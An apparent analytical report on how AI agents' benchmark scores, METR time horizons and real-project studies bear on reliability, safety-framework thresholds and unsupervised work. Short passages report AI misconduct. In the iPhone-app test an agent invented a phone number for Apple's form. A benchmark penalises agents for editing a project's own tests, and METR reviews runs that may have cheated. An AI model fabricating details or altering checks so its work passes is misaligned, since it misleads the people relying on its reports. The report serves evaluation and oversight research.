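An agent that fails every task every time scores 1 on outcome consistency. This raises the score of Claude 3 Haiku, which solved 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 solved three times as many, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.76 for Claude 3 Haiku.

The reason can be worked out from the dashboard's numbers, which fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3%, for instance, is 47 successes in 78 runs (three for each of the 26 tasks), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five for each task) gives that percentage. On that basis, Claude 3 Haiku got the same result in all three runs on 19 of the 26 tasks, and it failed all three runs on at least 16 of those.

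Rabanser and colleagues deliberately let an agent that always fails score well on outcome consistency, because they want to separate how often an agent fails from how erratic it is. They point out that a developer can fix or avoid a known set of failures. That is a fair defense if users know which tasks the agent fails. But outcome consistency should always appear next to accuracy or pass^k, where that agent would score zero.

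Consistency in the agent's actions is harder to defend as a general goal. A programmer may not care whether an agent adds a check to a login page first or to the server first, as long as both work. Princeton's *Methodology* explains that the team limits this problem by comparing only successful runs, and the team says users can leave this measure out where variety does no harm. Consistent actions matter more when an auditor has to verify how an agent reached a decision. But the overall score includes this measure by default, so two agents with equally consistent results can have different reliability scores.

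The confidence figures are the agent's own answers to one question asked after the task. A different question might produce better estimates. Other methods involve examining a model's internal calculations or training a second model to predict failures. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reports because companies don't give ordinary users access to the internals, and training a separate predictor takes a lot of data. Their results therefore show how useful an agent's stated confidence is to a customer, though the same model might be able to provide better estimates.

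Neither benchmark tests software engineering. A coding agent can often check its work by running tests, which a customer-service agent can't do, so its reliability could be quite different. There is some evidence that coding agents are inconsistent too. Six runs of SWE-agent had nearly the same total score, but the agent solved a somewhat different set of tasks each time. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark. The team plans to test Claude Code and Codex, and the CORE-Bench results suggest that this could change the results considerably.

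### Objections and the team's replies

Some of the criticism concerns the word "reliability", which engineers traditionally define as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The conference's reviewers asked the team to consider a title that emphasized measurement over definition. Rabanser and colleagues kept the title because the preprint was already well known, but added a reply. They argue that the traditional definition does not yet fit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what range of requests an agent will face. They present their measures as a practical first step. This seems reasonable, but it means that an agent's score of 0.84 is not a probability, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the agent will fail at work.

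The choice of measures is also partly subjective. Rabanser and colleagues write in their post on the preprint that they expected slow progress in reliability, so they chose their list of measures before running the experiments. That makes it less likely that they picked measures to fit their conclusion. But it doesn't determine how much weight each measure should get, and the result depends heavily on the weighting because predictability rose a lot and consistency did not.

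A more basic objection is that sufficiently accurate agents would not need separate reliability tests, because an agent that never fails is automatically consistent. The team agrees, but says agents are far from that point. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before these tests became unnecessary. If an airline's agent handles 1,000 bookings a day with 99% accuracy, it still gets ten wrong each day, and the airline doesn't know which ones.

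Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but it may still be improving quickly. The team calculated from the preprint's results that agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The study does not test that expectation, since no model in it had an overall reliability above 0.87.

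## Time horizons and safety thresholds: how coding scores become claims about autonomy

The CITP team thinks agents are far from accurate enough to do high-stakes work unsupervised. Many forecasters and safety researchers nevertheless treat rising coding scores as a sign that AI systems will soon work largely on their own. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems' scores on coding tasks are rising quickly.
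2. The tasks are a fair sample of real software work.
3. Software work is enough like AI research, and like other long jobs on a computer, that progress in one carries over to the others.
4. AI systems are therefore becoming able to do long jobs with less supervision, and safeguards should get stricter as the trend continues.

AI companies use a version of this argument in their safety frameworks, the policies that specify which abilities would require extra safeguards. Others use it to forecast or campaign, mostly with a chart from METR that expresses an AI system's ability as an amount of human working time.

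The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

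*AI 2027* also used SWE-bench as a marker. It predicted a score of 85% by late summer 2025, but the best score at that time was about 75%, as a commenter pointed out in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The best score on SWE-bench Verified passed 85% in April 2026, roughly eight months later than predicted.

### Coding scores in company safety frameworks

In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a risk category called "Model Autonomy", and OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as one of several tests for the category's "Medium" level. OpenAI acknowledged that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of that level. It also noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Because outsiders can improve a scaffold after a model's release, the framework called for repeated testing.

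A test like this is most useful for ruling out an ability. A model that can't fix a 15-minute bug in a well-kept Python project is very unlikely to be able to run a research project alone, so a low score is reassuring if the evaluator has tried good scaffolds. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model can run the project. Several models now score above 96% on SWE-bench Verified, so evaluators can no longer use it to rule out much.

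In its July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI still listed Preparedness Framework decisions among the uses of its capability measurements. It warned that faulty tests can distort safety cases, a company's arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI has also begun to publish measurements of agents at work inside the company. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a model. OpenAI's November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, covers how much researchers use agents, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Naam (2026) notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Google has started to release data on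 its own internal work in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

Some of the public evidence on Anthropic's models comes from METR. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not find the upper limit of its ability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on the tests, earlier trends and information from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

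Five months later METR directly assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. This finding is more relevant to a safety framework than any coding score. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the assessment, though they can rerun SWE-bench Verified despite its faults.

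### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmark percentages are a poor way to track progress over many years because they stop at 100%, and 60% on one benchmark has no clear relation to 60% on another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed human time as a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

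"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. In an eight-hour task, the agent has to make a financial simulation run 30 times faster on a graphics chip.

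METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the agent's horizon is $h$, then

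$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. To find the 80% horizon, set the odds of success to four to one. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length,

$$\log_2 h - \log_2 t = \frac{\ln 4}{0.6} \approx 2.3, \qquad t \approx \frac{h}{2^{2.3}} \approx \frac{h}{5}$$

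Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons, the length of tasks they complete 80% of the time, were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. At a fivefold gap, an agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time completes 24-minute tasks 80% of the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

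Kwa and colleagues also calculated a trend from SWE-bench Verified, using companies' published scores and the reviewers' estimates of how long each repair would take. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The time estimates probably explain part of this gap. The reviewers imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, and their estimates for the easiest tasks were well below the times METR's contractors needed. This makes the early, weak models' horizons too short, so the later growth looks too fast. The SWE-bench Verified results therefore support exponential growth but are poor evidence of its rate.

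### Week-long tasks and the limits of the scale

These estimates come from several versions of METR's task set, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
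| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, that more of those tasks had human completion times that were estimated rather than measured, and that the best models were solving nearly all the tasks. When a model rarely fails, the data give little information about the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. If a safety policy had required extra safeguards above 40 hours, nobody could have said whether Opus 4.6 was over the limit.

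Small decisions in the analysis also mattered more as METR ran out of tasks that were hard enough for newer models. In March 2026 METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less. Two months later it added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

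METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be expensive.

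In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that models would reach a one-month horizon, which they define as 167 working hours, in mid-2029. A horizon that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length around mid-2027. This simple calculation depends on an uncertain starting point, but its result is about two years earlier than the 2025 estimate.

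### How much the human times matter

A horizon can be wrong because the human times behind it are wrong. On METR's longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the method ignores the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

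The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The choice of people to time matters even more than the averaging. When METR had its own bug fixes redone, contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Agents did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. At those ratios, a contractor's 40-hour week is about two to eight hours of work for a maintainer. METR therefore fairly compares a horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do, but headlines about "a week of human work" usually omit that comparison.

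Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart are equal improvements. They reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But some of the growth in the GPT-4 era took less improvement than it appears to on the chart, and progress since then may have been more impressive than it looks.

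Developers could also train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 tasks were between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long, that METR had published descriptions of the tasks, and that most were machine-learning jobs or security puzzles, which AI companies already train for. METR keeps some tasks private and has people review runs that may have cheated. These measures prevent copied answers but not training on similar tasks.

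### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can check. *Understanding AI* argues that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that sometimes nobody has worked out what needs doing. SWE-bench tasks differ from workplace tasks in the same way.

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of a given length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

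This is good evidence against the claim that progress on messy work has stalled. It is weaker evidence against the objection that real work is fundamentally different from benchmark tasks, because a program scored even the messiest of these tasks. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. That fits its finding that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench patches that pass the tests.

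### From software work to AI research

Much of AI research is programming, so better coding agents should speed it up. But researchers also decide what to study and whether to believe a result. In the November update, METR tested this kind of judgment by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, of the Princeton team, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

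The models are improving here too. Faisal reports that every model's evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5's were rated "borderline above". But there are too few judgment tasks to calculate a useful trend.

The agents' performance is uneven even within technical work, according to OpenAI's internal figures. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

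The last figure is far below what METR's curve would suggest. With a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, an agent should complete a three-hour task about 90% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.6 \times \log_2(40/3)}} \approx 0.90$$

A success rate of 46% on three-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of about two and a half hours. The models and time estimates may differ, but only a large difference would explain a sixteenfold gap.

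Naam makes a similar comparison at the 80% success rate. He puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. He based those estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than on METR's own measurements of these models, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. Some of the tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, which would make the horizons on real tasks too short. Still, his conclusion agrees with the rougher calculation above and with a test by the research organization Epoch AI, in which none of six leading models met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

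Coding agents could still speed up research a lot. A researcher who hands over the checkable half of a job and keeps the rest may get twice as much done. If METR is right about Anthropic, this is roughly what is happening there, with people still choosing the direction. A safety threshold based on the speed of research could therefore take effect well before one based on whether an agent can work alone.

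### Success rates and supervision

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a 40-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at a week's work, so the horizon doesn't mean that a user can leave it alone with such a task.

The 50% success rate also doesn't apply evenly to every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This helps a user who knows which tasks are in which group, but the reliability study suggests that the agent itself often can't tell which group a task is in.

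METR doesn't report horizons at 99%, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and one faulty task could change the result. The fitted curve gives a rough idea. With a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon:

| Success rate | Task length for an agent with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes |

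The 99% figure depends on the curve keeping its shape far from the middle, where METR has little data. Broken tasks, or tasks that an agent always fails, would make the true horizon even shorter.

Whether a 50% success rate is high enough depends on the consequences of failure. It is far too low for booking flights but plenty for an attacker who can keep retrying. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks half the time would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm. It is therefore reasonable to base a safety policy about misuse on the 50% horizon, but a company deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work needs a much higher success rate.

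The 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at the same rate, so agents reach 80% success on a given task some time after they reach 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts this delay at two doublings of the time horizon, which took 14 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling. At 3.6 months per doubling and a slope of 0.6, the delay would be about eight months, and going from 50% to 99% would take a little over two years.

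## Real projects: whether higher scores mean agents can work unsupervised

For an agent to work unsupervised, it must be able to do the work and succeed nearly every time, and someone must allow it to work without review. Each of these conditions can change without the others. A company with an agent that can fix most of its bugs may still have an engineer read every change, because some are bad and nobody knows in advance which ones.

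Benchmark scores mostly show what agents can do when the task is clear and a program checks the answer. Studies of real work provide more evidence about how reliable agents are and how much freedom people give them.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench counts a repair as a success if it passes the tests, but in a real project a maintainer decides whether to accept it. To compare the two standards, METR (2026) paid four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

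The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches, which their projects had once accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of the tasks got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models scored 35 points lower with maintainers than with tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it.

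Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other code or did not fix the issue. METR also tried a lower standard, counting every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the gold patches met it, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so strict reviewing doesn't explain the gap.

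The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while most human contributors revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts could remove many of the faults, and it does not claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. The study is stronger evidence about unsupervised work, where no reviewer asks for revisions. Newer models may do better. METR found that scores from maintainers were rising more slowly than scores from tests, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

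These were small repairs, with gold patches that averaged 17 lines. METR's earlier review covered 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines, and agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole. That review tested only one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

### Code that gets worse with each change

Messy code may do no harm until somebody has to change it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs and then extend them several times. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for two more programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally support for another three languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of the first version has to rewrite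 much of it later.

GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem without a mistake. The standard is strict because each checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5's score rises to 28.1%. It passed the tests of the main features at 66.8% of the checkpoints.

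Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. They give each function $f$ a "mass" based on its cyclomatic complexity $CC$ (its number of paths) and its number of lines:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

A program's erosion is the share of its total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with four paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a combined mass of 160, so erosion is 200/360, or 56%.

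Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. It averaged 0.68 in their programs and 0.34 in 473 Python projects from GitHub. Claude Opus 4.7 expanded one program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding nearly identical branches for each new option. About 44% of the lines in the agents' programs were duplicated or wasteful, compared with 19% in the GitHub projects.

The comparison with human code is rough, since the agents wrote small new programs and many of the GitHub projects are large and mature. Erosion also rose in 53% of those projects. The experiment does not show that messy code caused the later failures, because later checkpoints also have more requirements.

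Prompting GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad coding habits reduced its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but also reduced the share of checkpoints it fully passed from 14.8% to 9.2%. Most models' code still got worse as the program grew. A maintainer who reviews each change can stop this early, but an agent that works alone for months has to build on the bad code it has already written.

### Short requests and larger jobs

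Developers usually give agents less information than a SWE-bench issue contains. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 coding-agent sessions that Yang, of the SWE-bench team, helped assemble. They took the first request from each session and kept the 718 that asked for a specific piece of work. In 88% of these, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro contained so little information.

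Kim and colleagues then cut 381 benchmark tasks down to the same level of detail, had a model rewrite them in a casual style, and kept the original tests. The average solve rate of seven models running in mini-SWE-agent fell by 6.4 percentage points. It fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

The casual style made no measurable difference. Scores fell because of missing information, especially about what the program should do instead. Removing that from bug reports lowered scores by 8 points, while removing the steps to reproduce the bug and the details of the user's system had no clear effect.

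Suppose a user writes that an export "crashes on an empty table". The fix could produce an empty file or a helpful error message, and only one of them may pass the hidden tests. Some of the 6.4 points therefore reflect unlucky guesses. In real use, the agent could ask, or the user could add the detail in a second message. Kim and colleagues did not study such exchanges, so their result applies best to an agent that gets one message and then works alone. They also did not test the strongest models, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

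In November 2026 the freelancing company Toptal released *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks that experienced engineers wrote for codebases they knew well. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, but the jobs are much larger than those in SWE-bench. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 in SWE-bench. The grader gives partial credit based on a list of requirements, typically ten. It caps the score if the agent misses an essential requirement, and in some tasks it gives zero for a serious violation such as editing the project's own tests.

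Seven models attempted each task five times. These are the results for the top four:

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |

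The 67.3% is an average of partial scores, so it isn't comparable to a resolve rate. Opus 5.5 usually did much of the job but finished all of it in only about a quarter of its runs.

The last two columns show how many tasks each model fully solved at least once and how many it solved in all five runs. Opus 5.5 solved 47 of the 100 tasks at least once, but only nine every time. It may not be reliable even on those nine, because an agent that succeeds 87% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding five times in a row. GPT-6 Astra solved fewer tasks at least once but more every time. Someone who can run an agent repeatedly and check the results may prefer Opus 5.5, while Astra looks like the better choice for a single unchecked attempt. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model got full credit in all five runs.

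Toptal chose these tasks because they were hard for current models, so the scores don't measure how well agents do on an average day's work. Vrdoljak and colleagues also discarded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. An agent that runs out of steps on a real job has failed, so repeating these runs may have made the scores slightly too high.

### Whether agents save developers time

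An imperfect agent can still be useful if fixing its work takes less time than doing the job by hand. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones allowed AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster.

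The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. An agent can help such people less than it can help a newcomer to the project, and the models are now old.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

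| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the second trial are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and AI would probably have helped most on those tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

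*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the trial's data. The speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large benefit. Nobody can calculate the speedup on tasks the developers never submitted.

The refusals show that developers had come to value AI highly. They are weaker evidence that AI made developers faster, since those in the first trial misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Both trials also measured people working with AI, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could do the job alone. An agent can save a developer a lot of time even if it needs constant correction.

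### An iPhone app and two research papers

The Princeton CITP team has begun testing agents on long tasks outside the usual controlled environments. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, which can inflate scores. An agent may also score too low because it fails on an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a website's check for bots. The team proposes studying a few real tasks closely, letting people help with such obstacles, and reading the full logs.

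For its first test, the team asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, to publish an iPhone app. The agent wrote a simple breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. This cost $25 and took about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent spent about another $975 checking whether Apple had replied.

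People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. According to the logs, the agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded only that the app was published.

One success shows that an agent can do this, but not how often it would succeed. The Princeton team sees early warning as the main purpose of such tests. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because agents may soon be able to flood the App Store with submissions.

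In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set agents a much harder test. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

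The two agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed good ideas, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and then dropped them. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. They had AI reviewers check their drafts, and the AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and their papers exceeded the conference's length limit.

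Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches, which they had spent months on. The scaffold is less likely to explain the failures, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly the same ways when the team repeated one of the tests in Codex. Stronger models have come out since. But an agent that can't tell when its work is inadequate needs somebody else to notice, so this weakness matters a great deal for unsupervised work.

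### How much freedom users give agents

Usage records show how far people trust agents, though the best public data come from a company that sells one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from a user's message to the point where the agent stops.

Experienced users are about twice as likely as new users to let the agent act without approving each step, and they do not seem to trust it less. New users tend to check every action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a problem. This saves time, but it depends on the user noticing the problem before the agent does damage.

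*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also shows that Claude Code's longest runs nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the typical turn lasts about 45 seconds. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its models could already work more independently than people let them.

That is plausible, but people may have good reasons to limit how long agents work alone. A model that could work alone for five hours might still make a serious mistake in one session out of 20. The running times are also not comparable to METR's time horizons.

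In June Anthropic published a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Both studies covered interactive use, so they provide little evidence about agents that run on a schedule with nobody watching, which are the agents people have given the most freedom.

### The view from inside Anthropic

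AI companies use agents more heavily than almost anyone else. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

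On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower, and METR's first trial gives good reason to be careful with such estimates.

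In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people still supervised the work, so the estimate doesn't measure unsupervised research. But such a large increase would be hard to explain by lenient ratings alone, unless the ratings also became much more lenient in those six months.

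Research speed has not increased as much as code output. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, but this estimate compares two periods, not research with and without AI.

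### Two readings of the evidence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new ability changes the world only after developers have turned it into dependable products and organizations have learned to use them. Both steps take time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Much of the evidence from real work fits this view. Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests, the best model on Toptal's tasks solves far more of them at least once than on every attempt, and users still do most of the planning.

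Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply similar reasoning to AI research. They expect quick gains on tasks that a program can check, such as making models run faster. But they think overall progress will be limited by whatever remains slow, which could be human judgment, computing power or physical experiments. They acknowledge that they are known for this view and that it could influence their research, so they recruited collaborators who don't all share it.

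Their argument rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI does half of the work of research 100 times faster, research as a whole becomes only about twice as fast. If it does 95% of the work at that speed, research becomes about 17 times as fast.

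Anthropic's case for rapid progress depends on agents being able to do a large share of AI research. The company argues that most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents are already good at this. In its account, choosing a direction is less than 10% of the work, so agents could speed up research enormously even if they never learned to choose well. Slow adoption elsewhere would hardly matter, because the companies that build the agents can use them immediately.

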